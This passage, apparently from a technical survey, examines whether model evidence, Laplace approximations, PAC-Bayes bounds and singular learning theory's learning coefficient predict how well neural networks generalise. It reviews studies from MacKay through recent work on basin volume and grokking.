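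The evidence that curvature predicts language-model performance still comes from very few models. Above a billion parameters, it consists mainly of checkpoints from a few open models, Yano and colleagues' comparison of schedules, and Watts and colleagues' pair of runs. None of these studies ranks a large collection of separately pre-trained models with equal loss, which Jiang and colleagues could do with small image classifiers. Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat, but there is little evidence there either. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have barely discussed the correlation between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a popular method that trains small matrices added to a model's weights.

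## Laplace's approximation to the model evidence, and how well it predicts test performance

Most of the studies so far, including those of language models, measure curvature by λmax, the trace or the rise in loss along a chosen direction. None of these measures determines how much extra training loss to accept for a flatter solution. Model evidence does, because it combines the training loss, the size of the weights and every eigenvalue of the Hessian into one score. It also requires no validation data. But it depends on a prior over the weights, and it measures how well the model would have predicted the training examples one at a time, starting with no data, not how well the trained network predicts new data.

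### From an integral to a sum over eigenvalues

A Bayesian model is an architecture together with a prior over its weights. Its evidence Z is the probability of the training labels when the weights come at random from the prior. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability, the labels have probability e^(−mL(w)) for given weights w, where mL(w) is the loss summed over the m examples. With k weights and a Gaussian prior of precision α on each,

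Z = (α/2π)^(k/2) ∫ exp(−mL(w) − α‖w‖²/2) dw

This integral has no exact solution for a deep network. Laplace's method replaces the exponent with its quadratic approximation at a minimum of the penalised loss, mL(w) + α‖w‖²/2. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the summed loss's Hessian there. Moving a distance cᵢ along eigenvector i raises the penalised loss by ½(λᵢ + α)cᵢ², so the integral splits into k one-dimensional Gaussian integrals, each equal to √(2π/(λᵢ + α)). Collecting the factors and taking logarithms gives the Laplace evidence:

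log Z ≈ −mL(w) − (α/2)‖w‖² − ½ Σ log(1 + λᵢ/α)

The first term rewards a good fit, and the second penalises weights that are large relative to the prior's width. The third, the log-determinant term from the first section, is the logarithm of the Occam factor, which compares the width of the posterior with that of the prior in every direction. If λ/α is 99 along some direction, the posterior is a tenth as wide as the prior there, and the log evidence falls by log 10, or 2.3 nats.

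Networks A and B from the first section have penalties of 28 and 347 nats at α = 0.1. If their training losses and weight norms are equal, A's log evidence is 319 nats higher. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, the posterior odds are about 10¹³⁸ to 1 for A, although the traces are almost equal and λmax favours B. A small difference in training loss could reverse this result. With 10,000 training examples, 319 nats is 0.032 nats per example, so B would have the higher evidence if its average training loss were lower by more than that.

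The Bayesian information criterion, a cruder formula, adds a penalty of ½ log m for every weight. It assumes that every eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of examples, m, and drops all terms that don't grow with m. For a network with 28 million weights and 50,000 examples, the penalty is about 3,000 nats per example, which is too large to be useful. The Laplace formula adds almost no penalty for directions with eigenvalues far below α (the next section covers eigenvalues of exactly zero).

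### The same quantity from a PAC-Bayes bound

The PAC-Bayes calculation in the theory section added equal noise to every weight. Now let the noise have its own variance sᵢ² along each eigenvector, and centre the prior on the origin with variance 1/α. Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, start from a bound by Catoni that is tightest when the noise distribution Q minimises

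m · (average training loss under Q) + KL(Q‖P)

In the quadratic approximation, this equals

mL(w) + ½ Σ λᵢsᵢ² + (α/2)‖w‖² + ½ Σ (αsᵢ² − 1 − log αsᵢ²)

Setting the derivative with respect to each sᵢ² to zero gives

sᵢ² = 1/(λᵢ + α)

which is the variance that Laplace's method assigns to the posterior. Substituting it back leaves exactly minus the Laplace log evidence. The log-determinant penalty is therefore the price of the best noise, and it has two parts. The noise raises the summed training loss by ½ Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α), half the effective number of parameters, and the divergence supplies the rest. For B, the two parts are 250 and 97 nats, and for A they are 10 and 18. (McAllester's square-root bound weights the two parts differently, so the match is exact only for the linear form above.)

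Germain and colleagues prove the general result without the quadratic approximation. The true Bayesian posterior is the best of all distributions Q and gives the minimum, −log Z, so higher evidence means a tighter bound. Suppose the log evidence is −2,000 nats on 10,000 examples, or −0.2 per example, and the loss always lies between 0 and 4. Then, with 95% confidence, the expected test loss is at most 0.74.

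Like the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, this bound applies to randomly drawn weights and does not rank trained networks. It also requires a bounded loss, and cross-entropy is unbounded unless the prior rules out very confident mistakes. Germain and colleagues derive a version for certain unbounded losses, but it adds a constant that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

### MacKay's hundred networks

The first large test is much older than this theory. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) reports a good correlation between evidence and generalisation for models well matched to their problem. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* plots results for about a hundred small networks of varying complexity, all trained on the same interpolation task. Test error followed the log evidence closely, but the networks with the lowest training error did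 not have the lowest test error.

The correlation between the evidence and test performance was much weaker when all the weights had to share one decay rate. A shared rate is hard to justify because the appropriate size of a weight depends on the units of the data. If someone records the inputs in grams instead of kilograms, the first layer's weights must be a thousand times smaller to compute the same function. The later layers' weights stay the same, so the same shared rate can't suit both versions.

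MacKay also used the evidence to choose α. Raising log α by a small amount ε changes the Laplace log evidence by about

(ε/2) · (γ − α‖w‖²)

where γ is the effective number of parameters. (This holds the eigenvalues fixed.) The best α is therefore γ/‖w‖². A network with 20 effective parameters and a squared weight length of 200 should have α = 0.1. Since γ itself depends on α, the calculation alternates with training until both settle.

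MacKay saw four advantages in this approach over using a validation set. All the data remain available for training, the settings can change during training, the objective is less noisy, and its gradient makes it possible to tune many settings at once. MacKay called the correlation between the evidence and generalisation "surprisingly good" but acknowledged that no theory yet connected the two.

### Smith and Le on rescaling and batch size

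Smith and Le revived the method for deep learning, starting with the logistic regression described in the first section, for which they could compute every eigenvalue. They compared its evidence with that of a model that gives each label a probability of one half, whose log evidence on 800 examples is −555 nats. The regression's evidence was lower than this at every strength of weight decay when the labels were random, but higher over a range of strengths when the labels were true. With true labels, the evidence also peaked where the test cross-entropy was lowest. Since the evidence was computed from the training set alone, it did predict test performance, though this result covers only the strength of weight decay in one simple model.

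They also answered Dinh and colleagues' objection that rescaling the weights can make any minimum sharp. Rescaling the model consistently means rescaling its prior too. If the two-weight network from the counterexamples is rescaled from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the first weight's prior precision falls from α to α/100 and the second's rises from α to 100α. The weight-size penalty is α at both solutions, and the log-determinant term is also the same.

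If someone instead keeps the original prior and picks the solution (10, 0.1), weight decay is the better answer. It favours weights of equal size, so (10, 0.1) is not a minimum of the penalised loss and the Laplace formula does not apply to it. More general changes of coordinates are still a problem because, as Smith and Le note, they can alter the Laplace estimate while leaving the true evidence unchanged.

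In their best-known experiment, Smith and Le trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images at a fixed learning rate and found that test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude, and to the size of the training set once that exceeded about 20,000 images. They explain the peak as a balance between the gradient, which pulls the weights towards deep minima, and the noise from small batches, which drives them towards broad ones. On their account, the evidence is highest at the best compromise between depth and breadth.

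The scaling rules support the claim that gradient noise matters, as do Kaur and colleagues' later experiments. But they provide little information about the evidence, which Smith and Le did not compute for this network. Smith and Le also trained the network without weight decay, which makes α zero and the penalty in the formula infinite, so the evidence that the noise is supposed to maximise is not well defined. When they added weight decay, the difference between small and large batches shrank considerably.

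### Double descent

As a network grows wider, its test loss can fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The number of weights increases throughout, so it can't explain the second fall. Maddox and colleagues proposed explaining it with the effective number of parameters. A network that is only just large enough to fit its training data has to set its weights precisely, so the data determine many directions in weight space. A wider network has more ways to fit the same data and can settle in a region where the data determine fewer directions.

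They trained ResNet-18s of varying width on CIFAR-100, and convolutional networks of varying width and depth on the same images. Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, these were the correlations with test loss (ordinary correlations, not Kendall's τ):

| Measure | Varying width | Varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of parameters | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness, equal noise on all weights | −0.84 | −0.86 |
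| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Path norm | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of the path norm | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The effective number of parameters clearly beat both measures of sharpness. The correlation for one of those measures had the wrong sign, partly because equal noise on every weight adds up to a larger perturbation in a larger network. But the logarithm of the path norm, which adds up the squared weights along every route from input to output, did at least as well without using curvature. Maddox and colleagues object that the path norm is sensitive to the range of network sizes and doesn't explain why a network should generalise. The objection is fair as a point about explanation, but the correlations alone don't favour curvature.

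The computation also used only the 100 largest eigenvalues of each ResNet. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and earlier measurements found roughly one outlier per class, so the effective parameter count probably reflects the outliers and omits much of the bulk. In network A, the bulk contributed about half of the effective parameters. Maddox and colleagues warn that the count changes with the parameterisation, and networks of different widths don't have the same weights.

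### Making the determinant affordable

Computing the log-determinant of the full Hessian is infeasible for a large network, so any practical estimate replaces the Hessian with an approximation. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) use the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which keeps the log-determinant defined. On small datasets, they can compute its determinant exactly from a smaller matrix with one row for each combination of example and class.

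On larger datasets they use a Kronecker-factored approximation. It drops all curvature between layers, a step that the measurements on language models called into question, and describes each layer by two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. If these have eigenvalues aᵢ and bⱼ, the layer's penalty is

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ log(1 + aᵢbⱼ/α)

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but this formula requires only the eigenvalues of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. The option that requires the least computation keeps only the diagonal entries of G.

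Discarding entries biases the result in a known direction. By a theorem of Hadamard, the determinant of a matrix like G + αI is never greater than the product of its diagonal entries, so the diagonal approximation can only overstate the penalty. Dropping the blocks between layers also overstates it, though by less. (The Kronecker factors then approximate each remaining block, which can introduce errors in either direction.)

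The bias can remove the information that distinguishes the evidence from the trace. Suppose the eigenvectors of network A are spread evenly over its 1,000 weights. Every diagonal entry of its Hessian is then about 0.101, the trace divided by 1,000. At α = 0.1, the diagonal penalty is 349 nats instead of the correct 28, so A looks slightly more complex than B, whose penalty is still 347. This may help explain why the soft rank was a weaker predictor in Shoham and colleagues' tests when they used only the diagonal.

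Immer and colleagues also try the empirical Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradients for the actual labels. It takes even less computation but shrinks faster as the network becomes confident. For the one-weight classifier from the counterexamples, the Gauss–Newton curvature is p(1 − p) and the empirical Fisher value is (1 − p)². At p = 0.99, these are 0.0099 and 0.0001.

### Choosing settings without validation data

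With these approximations, Immer and colleagues turned MacKay's method into an algorithm for larger networks. They train the weights as usual, with a separate prior precision for each layer. In the image experiments, they compute the Laplace evidence every ten passes through the data and take 100 gradient steps on the precisions. The Kronecker-factored version roughly doubles the training time. After training, they use the evidence to choose between architectures.

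These are some of the test accuracies:

| Network and data | Baseline | Kronecker-factored | Diagonal empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 88.1% | 89.8% | 85.7% |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 91.4% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 86.1% | 85.8% |

The baselines used cross-validation to choose a prior precision, except for the ResNet, which used previously published settings. Diagonal approximations, which MacKay had expected to be no good, worked for convolutional networks but not for fully connected ones. The diagonal version's log evidence was 0.16 to 0.39 nats per example lower than the Kronecker-factored version's in all four cases. Hadamard's theorem predicts a lower value, although the two versions also trained the networks differently.

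Part of the gain comes from better regularisation, since the baseline had little. When Immer and colleagues added data augmentation on CIFAR-10, the baseline ResNet matched the method's accuracy, though its probabilities remained less reliable. The method matched or beat cross-validation on six of eight small regression datasets. Its worst failure was on a dataset of yacht measurements, where the full Gauss–Newton version had a test loss of 5.9 nats, against 1.0 for a cross-validated Laplace model.

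Immer and colleagues also ranked about 40 architectures on each of three datasets, this time with the diagonal approximation. Spearman's rank correlation, which tends to be higher than Kendall's τ, was 0.97 between evidence and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.69 on Fashion-MNIST. They attribute the lower value to the evidence ranking much smaller networks above slightly more accurate ones. The networks compared on CIFAR include both plain convolutional networks and ResNets, and range from very narrow to wide, so large differences between families and sizes probably account for much of the 0.97.

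These ResNets have no batch normalisation because it conflicts with a Gaussian prior. Shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer would lower the weight-size penalty without making the network simpler.

### When evidence and generalisation come apart

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that evidence is the right answer to a different question. It can be written as a sum over the training examples in any fixed order:

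log Z = Σ log p(yₙ | examples 1 to n − 1)

The log evidence is the sum of the model's log probabilities for each label after learning from the earlier ones. The last terms resemble test performance, but the sum gives equal weight to the first terms, which depend mostly on the prior.

A model's log evidence can include a large penalty for poor early predictions even if the model ends up predicting well, as a standard approximation shows. After n examples, a correctly specified model with k well-determined parameters has an expected loss on the next example about k/(2n) nats higher than with the best possible weights. Adding up this excess over m examples gives the familiar (k/2) log m. With k = 100, the excess losses between the 100th and the 10,000th example total about 230 nats. The second half of the data contributes only 35 of these, and the expected excess loss at the end is 0.005 nats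 per example.

Lotfi and colleagues construct such a case using models whose evidence can be computed exactly. They draw 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, with small coefficients at the higher frequencies. One model includes all nine frequencies and the other only three, and the prior gives every coefficient a standard deviation of 1. The nine-frequency model fits the true function much better, but its log evidence is 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model. It predicts new points better once there are about 50 training examples, yet its evidence remains lower until there are 297. With a prior that favours small coefficients at high frequencies, the nine-frequency model has high evidence and also predicts well, so the failure comes from the poor prior rather than from Laplace's approximation.

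For deep networks, they repeated Immer and colleagues' comparison with 25 convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The prior made all the difference to how evidence related to test accuracy:

| Study | Prior precision | Relation to test performance |
|---|---|---|
| MacKay | separate rates for groups of weights | very good |
| MacKay | one shared rate | much poorer |
| Immer and colleagues | optimised for each layer | 0.69 to 0.97 |
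| Lotfi and colleagues | fixed at 100 | positive |
| Lotfi and colleagues | fixed at 0.1 or 0.001 | negative |
| Lotfi and colleagues | one shared value, optimised | positive overall, negative among plain convolutional networks |
| Lotfi and colleagues | optimised for each layer | positive, and stronger |

Changing the prior precision α barely affected the models' accuracy but changed their ranking by evidence. In the formula, cutting α from 100 to 0.001 increases the complexity penalty by up to ½ log(100,000), or 5.8 nats, for each direction the data determine. Larger networks tend to have more such directions, so with a weak prior the Laplace evidence ranks models roughly by size, favouring smaller ones. In these experiments the larger networks were often more accurate, so the correlation between evidence and accuracy became negative.

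Laplace's method also introduces error because it describes only one minimum. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with observations centred on sin(w), where w has a uniform prior between −a and a. Widening the prior adds one or two equally good values of w for every 2π, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace estimate falls because it includes only one of these values. In a neural network, reordering the hidden units produces equally good copies of every minimum. A layer of 100 units has 100! orderings, and if all the copies are separate minima, the correct log evidence is 364 nats above the Laplace estimate. For 1,000 units, the correction is 5,912 nats. This correction cancels when comparing networks of equal width, but otherwise the usual estimate is biased against wide layers.

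Optimising the prior for each layer removed the negative correlation, but Lotfi and colleagues consider the choice arbitrary. The correlation fails if too few settings are optimised, as it did with a single shared precision, but the prior itself can overfit if there are too many. In the extreme case, a very narrow prior could be centred on an overfitted solution, and the evidence would then equal that solution's training likelihood, with no penalty. The objection about optimising too few settings seems too strong. MacKay's point about units is a principled reason to give at least the first and last layers their own scales, whatever the effect on the correlation, though it doesn't settle how many more scales to use.

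The PAC-Bayes guarantee requires a prior fixed before seeing the data, so Lotfi and colleagues conclude that tuning a continuous setting by gradient descent forfeits the guarantee for the bound as written. Restricting the setting to a grid of permitted values, as Dziugaite and Roy did for the prior's variance, restores the guarantee but adds a penalty of log N nats for N possible priors. Immer and colleagues tune up to about 400 precisions in a ResNet. If each must take one of 100 values chosen in advance, the penalty is 400 log 100, or 1,842 nats, which is 0.037 nats per example on 50,000 images.

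### The conditional evidence

To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms of the sum. The conditional evidence is the probability that the model gives to the later examples after learning from the earlier ones. In the sine-wave example, they conditioned on 85 of the 100 points, and the nine-frequency model now scored higher, at 28.9 against 11.5. Among the 25 image networks, the conditional evidence correlated positively with test accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation.

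For the deep networks, Lotfi and colleagues trained on 80% of the training data, tuned the width of the Laplace posterior on 5%, and computed the predictive probability of the remaining 15%. This is close to an ordinary validation loss, and the validation loss of the same averaged predictions correlated with test accuracy about equally well. Lotfi and colleagues don't regard the resemblance as a defect, and they found the conditional version useful for tuning large numbers of settings in Gaussian processes built on neural networks, especially with little data. But the conditional version requires held-out data, and the evidence was originally attractive because it could judge a network without any. We can also infer little from the conditional version's success about whether curvature on the training set predicts generalisation.

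### Invariances and pruning

The early terms help when choosing which constraints a model should obey. Suppose one model treats rotated copies of an image as the same and another doesn't. The second can fit any training set at least as well, so comparing training losses never gives a reason to choose the first. But if the labels don't depend on rotation, the first model can predict a rotated digit correctly after seeing an upright one, which raises its evidence from the start. Lotfi and colleagues accept this use of the evidence, citing van der Wilk and colleagues (2018) and later work by Immer and colleagues, who learn such invariances from the training data by maximising the evidence.

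Pruning follows from giving each weight its own prior precision. Consider one weight in isolation, with curvature λ and best-fitting value ŵ in the absence of a prior. Its evidence is proportional to the density of ŵ under a Gaussian with variance 1/α + 1/λ, which is highest when

1/α = ŵ² − 1/λ

If the right-hand side is negative, the best α is infinite and the prior fixes the weight at zero. Maximising the evidence therefore removes every weight with λŵ² < 1. Setting a weight to zero raises the summed training loss by ½λŵ², so these are the weights whose removal raises it by less than half a nat. For example, a weight of 0.1 is removed if its curvature is 25 but kept if its curvature is 400.

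λŵ² does not change when the weight and its curvature are rescaled together, and it also appears on the diagonal of the rescaled Hessian in adaptive sharpness. Here a high value is a reason to keep the weight rather than a sign of poor generalisation. The rule ignores interactions between weights, so it can miss cases where the network can lose either of two weights but not both. Giving each weight its own precision also creates the kind of flexible prior that Lotfi and colleagues warn about, so high evidence after pruning is weak support for the pruned network without a measurement of its test error.

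## Where the quadratic approximation fails: degenerate minima and basin volume

The Laplace formula treats the loss along every eigenvector as a parabola. If an eigenvalue is zero, the parabola is a flat line and the formula adds no penalty for that direction. This is correct if the loss is constant in that direction, as it is along the rescaling directions of a ReLU network. But a loss that rises as the fourth power of the distance from the minimum also has zero curvature there, so the Hessian is the same even though the data do restrict the weights.

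A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue, and large networks have many eigenvalues that are zero or too small to tell from zero. Suppose the summed loss along a direction with zero eigenvalue is mw⁴ for m = 10,000 examples, and the prior on w has precision 1. The Laplace penalty is zero, but the log evidence is 2.6 nats lower than if the loss were constant. (For a loss of mw², the penalty would be 5.0 nats.) This error matters if a network has thousands of such directions.

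### How fast the volume shrinks

We can distinguish constant directions from slowly rising ones by measuring how the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε does. For the loss w², these weights satisfy |w| < √ε, an interval of length 2ε^½. For w⁴, the length is 2ε^¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval a hundredfold and the second tenfold, but doesn't change the length along a constant direction.

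With two weights, the directions can also interact. The last row below counts only weights between −1 and 1:

| Loss | Eigenvalues at the origin | Volume with loss below ε | Volume at ε = 0.0001 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 2ε^½ | 0.02 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 0 | 2ε^¼ | 0.2 | ¼ |
| w₁² + w₂² | 2, 2 | πε | 0.0003 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0, 0 | 2ε^½ (2 + log(1/ε)) | 0.22 | ½ |

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses the last example to introduce the general rule. For small ε and any analytic loss (one that equals its own Taylor series near each point), the volume is approximately

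V(ε) ≈ c ε^κ (log(1/ε))^(q−1)

The exponent κ is the learning coefficient, and q is its multiplicity, which is 2 at the origin in the last row and 1 in the other rows. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the definition to the neighbourhood of a single solution. They also interpret κ as a description length, because halving an already small tolerance adds about κ bits to the description.

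At a minimum with k weights and no zero eigenvalues, κ is k/2. Degeneracy lowers κ, but a minimum with more zero eigenvalues does not always have a smaller κ. For example, the loss w₁²w₂² is zero along both axes. Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0 at (1, 0), and both are 0 at the origin, where the axes cross. The origin is therefore flatter as measured by λmax, but κ is ½ at both points, and the crossing adds only the logarithmic factor.

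Lau and colleagues prove that κ does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates. In the two-weight network with target 1, κ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so it avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against λmax. This invariance also means that κ contains no information about the size of the non-zero eigenvalues. Networks A and B from the first section each have 1,000 positive eigenvalues, so κ is 500 for both. In the quadratic approximation, however, A's low-loss region has 10⁹⁸⁰ times the volume of B's, and only the constant c reflects that difference.

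### What Watanabe proved

The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same predictions. As Levine sets it out, Watanabe's theorem has two parts. Let L₀ be the average training loss at the best possible weights, and Z the model evidence. For a large number of examples m,

−log Z ≈ mL₀ + κ log m

expected excess test loss ≈ κ/m

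The excess is measured from the lowest achievable test loss, and κ is the smallest value it takes over the optimal weights. The two parts are consistent, since summing an excess of κ/n from n = 1 to m gives about κ log m.

If κ is k/2, the first formula gives the Bayesian information criterion, whose penalty is far too large for deep networks. In singular models, κ can be far below k/2, so the theory is at least consistent with a large network generalising. With 50,000 examples, a κ of 5,000 would give an excess of only 0.1 nats, however many weights the network has.

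It also describes a trade-off between fit and simplicity. Suppose one group of solutions has an average loss 0.001 nats lower than another, but a κ that is 10 higher. If nothing else differs, the posterior favours the simpler group until m × 0.001 exceeds 10 log m, at about 117,000 examples, and the lower-loss group after that.

The theorem covers Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability, but not a single network trained by SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to connect the two by modelling the later part of training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles into a version of the posterior adjusted for which regions it can reach. Their derivation assumes large batches and uses a single number for gradient noise, which varies by direction. The second simplification is serious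 because this variation led SGD to sharp solutions in Xu and colleagues' linear networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think training probably does not sample from the posterior. They find it more plausible that training ends in one of several separate basins, with probability roughly proportional to each basin's volume.

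### Spare units and the rank of the Hessian

Calculating κ exactly requires algebraic geometry, and mathematicians have done it for only a few kinds of network, including deep linear ones. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on κ for networks with one hidden layer. For example, a network with one input, one output and 100 hidden units with the smooth activation function swish has 200 weights, so k/2 is 100. If the true function needs only one unit, κ is at most 6.2 at the solution where the other 99 units have zero weights.

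In Kurumadani's explanation of the bound, the needed unit contributes 2 to 2κ, one for each of its weights. The contribution from the 99 spare input weights is bounded by counting how many of the orders of swish's non-zero derivatives at zero (1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on) can be added up before the total exceeds 99. The first ten orders sum to 91, and the remaining 8 is 40% of the eleventh order, 20, so the spare weights contribute at most 10.4 and 2κ is at most 12.4. The Hessian has rank 2 at this solution, so it does not capture whatever the spare units contribute through higher-order terms.

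Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove a general relation between the two quantities at any local minimum of an analytic population loss:

rank(H) ≤ 2κ

Here H is the Hessian of the population loss, not the training loss, and r is its rank. In suitable coordinates, the loss near the minimum is a sum of r squares plus a non-negative remainder. Removing the remainder can only enlarge the low-loss region and lower the exponent κ. The r squares alone have an exponent of r/2, so κ is at least r/2. The effective number of parameters for H is the sum of λ/(λ + α) over its r nonzero eigenvalues. Each term is below 1, so the sum is at most r, which is at most 2κ. A small κ therefore guarantees a small effective number, but the reverse doesn't hold.

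Muta and Imaizumi then derive a generalisation bound that grows with √(κ/m). It applies only if training ends close enough to a global minimum of the population loss. Its main term is 96√(2κ/m) times constants that depend on the problem. Even if those constants equal 1, bringing the term below 1 takes 92 million examples when κ is 5,000. The proof obtains the key estimate using the rank of the Hessian, then replaces the rank with the larger number 2κ. Keeping the rank would give a tighter result, so the theorem is not evidence that κ is more informative than the spectrum.

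One of their examples also shows that κ does not determine test error. They factorise a 10 × 3 matrix of rank 1 into two matrices with an inner dimension of 2, and calculate κ at three exact solutions. All three compute the same function, but κ is 7 at two of them and 10.5 at the other. So although smooth changes of coordinates don't change κ, it can differ between weights that give identical predictions.

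### Estimating κ by sampling

To estimate κ in networks too large for exact calculation, Lau and colleagues perturb the trained weights w* at random and measure the rise in training loss. The perturbed weights come from a probability density proportional to

exp(−mβL(w) − (b/2)‖w − w*‖²), with β = 1/log m

The first term makes low-loss weights more likely, and the second keeps the samples near w*. The estimate is

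κ̂ = mβ · (average L(w) − L(w*))

With b close to zero, a loss of w² gives exactly ½ and a loss of w⁴ gives ¼. These perturbations spread further along flat directions, unlike the noise used in ordinary average-case sharpness, which is the same whatever the shape of the minimum.

In a quadratic valley, the estimate has a familiar form:

κ̂ = ½ Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + b log m)

This estimate is half the effective number of parameters, with b log m in place of the prior precision α. If b log m is 0.1, the estimate is 10 for network A and 250 for network B, although the true κ is 500 for both. The estimate can therefore differ between networks with the same κ, and the difference comes from ordinary curvature.

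Lau and colleagues draw the samples by stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches and adds Gaussian noise to each step. They report accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with the smallest κ of any optimal solution, which is only a lower bound on κ at the solution tested. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that SGLD agreed with a slower sampler on a small ReLU network. This agreement supports the sampling, but the true κ for that network is unknown.

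Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter test from linear networks whose local κ they could calculate exactly. All five samplers they tried could be accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs diverged at the step sizes where it was accurate. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size for each weight, worked over a wider range of step sizes and ordered networks by κ more reliably. On the attention heads of a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without any warning. No theorem guarantees that these methods converge, because the existing proofs assume a limit on gradient growth that deep linear networks exceed.

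### Measuring the volume itself

Since κ leaves out the constant c, another option is to estimate the volume directly. Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights, choose a random direction u, and search for the distance r(u) at which the network's predictions have changed by a set amount, usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats. The volume is proportional to the average of r(u)^k over all directions, where k is the number of weights.

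That power makes the average very hard to estimate. With 1,000 weights, a direction in which the boundary is 1% further away counts about 21,000 times as much. In a quadratic valley, r(u)² is inversely proportional to the curvature uᵀHu, which for a typical direction is close to the trace divided by k. The volume estimated from a typical sample therefore depends almost entirely on the trace. This estimate is right for network B but too small by a factor of more than 10⁹⁰⁰ for network A, so the two volumes would look almost equal.

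According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), such estimates also omit any part of the basin that a straight line from the centre cannot reach, and they can change when the layers are rescaled. The estimates are still useful, according to the paper, because the basin's true volume may be infinite and the test loss may vary widely within the basin.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the underestimate by sampling flat directions more often. They identify these directions from the diagonal of the Hessian or from running averages that the optimiser Adam already stores. They also replace plain volume with the probability that weights drawn from the network's initial distribution land in the region, which stays finite even if some weights have no effect. For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is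 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits normally used to store a number. Either the estimate is still far too small or the trained weights are very unlikely under the initial distribution, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close the estimate is to the true value.

They also found that the volume of Pythia's region shrank roughly as ε^(k/2), as it would in a quadratic valley without zero eigenvalues. They suggest this may be because they measured changes in predictions rather than loss, or because they used the initial distribution. The sampling could also explain it, since almost every random direction has some curvature. Then r(u) shrinks as √ε and r(u)^k as ε^(k/2), even if half the eigenvalues are exactly zero. The result is therefore weak evidence against degeneracy.

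To test whether volume is related to generalisation, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. One had an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images, so it fitted the training data but generalised worse. It ended with the smaller volume, as they had predicted. However, the test compared only one pair of networks, and the extra term could have reduced the volume in ways unrelated to ordinary overfitting. Volume also shrank throughout Pythia's training as the model improved, so a smaller volume suggests worse generalisation only when comparing networks that fit their training data equally well.

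Even an exact volume would predict generalisation only if large regions contain good solutions and training tends to find them. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy in networks with binary weights. Networks trained with gradient-based methods generalised better than networks sampled at random from those that fit the training data, but this advantage generally shrank as the training set grew. Volume may therefore explain more of a network's generalisation when data are plentiful.

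### Comparisons with test error and the spectrum

The main evidence that κ predicts test error in ordinary networks comes from Lau and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. Raising the learning rate, reducing the batch size and increasing momentum, one at a time, each lowered the estimates of κ and raised test accuracy. Changing these same settings can also make sharpness look predictive, because it can change sharpness and test error together. Stronger weight decay also lowered the estimates of κ, whereas it raised λmax in Granziol's experiments. This difference is promising, but the two studies used different networks, and Lau and colleagues do not report how well the estimates rank networks trained with the same settings.

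Most other applications follow a single network through training. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses κ as its main tool for studying how small transformers develop. Kurumadani reports that Hoogland and colleagues used changes in the estimate to divide a transformer's training into stages, many of which coincided with changes in its behaviour. κ can therefore be useful for finding when something changed, even if its value is little help in judging which of two finished networks is better.

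Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, come closest to comparing κ directly with the spectrum. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units to add numbers modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, and measured both κ and the Hessian trace. Both rose while the networks were memorising, peaked before validation accuracy jumped, and then fell. Once accuracy had levelled off, the estimate of κ kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. The trace therefore signalled the transition about as well as κ did, and the two disagreed only when there was almost no change in accuracy left to predict.

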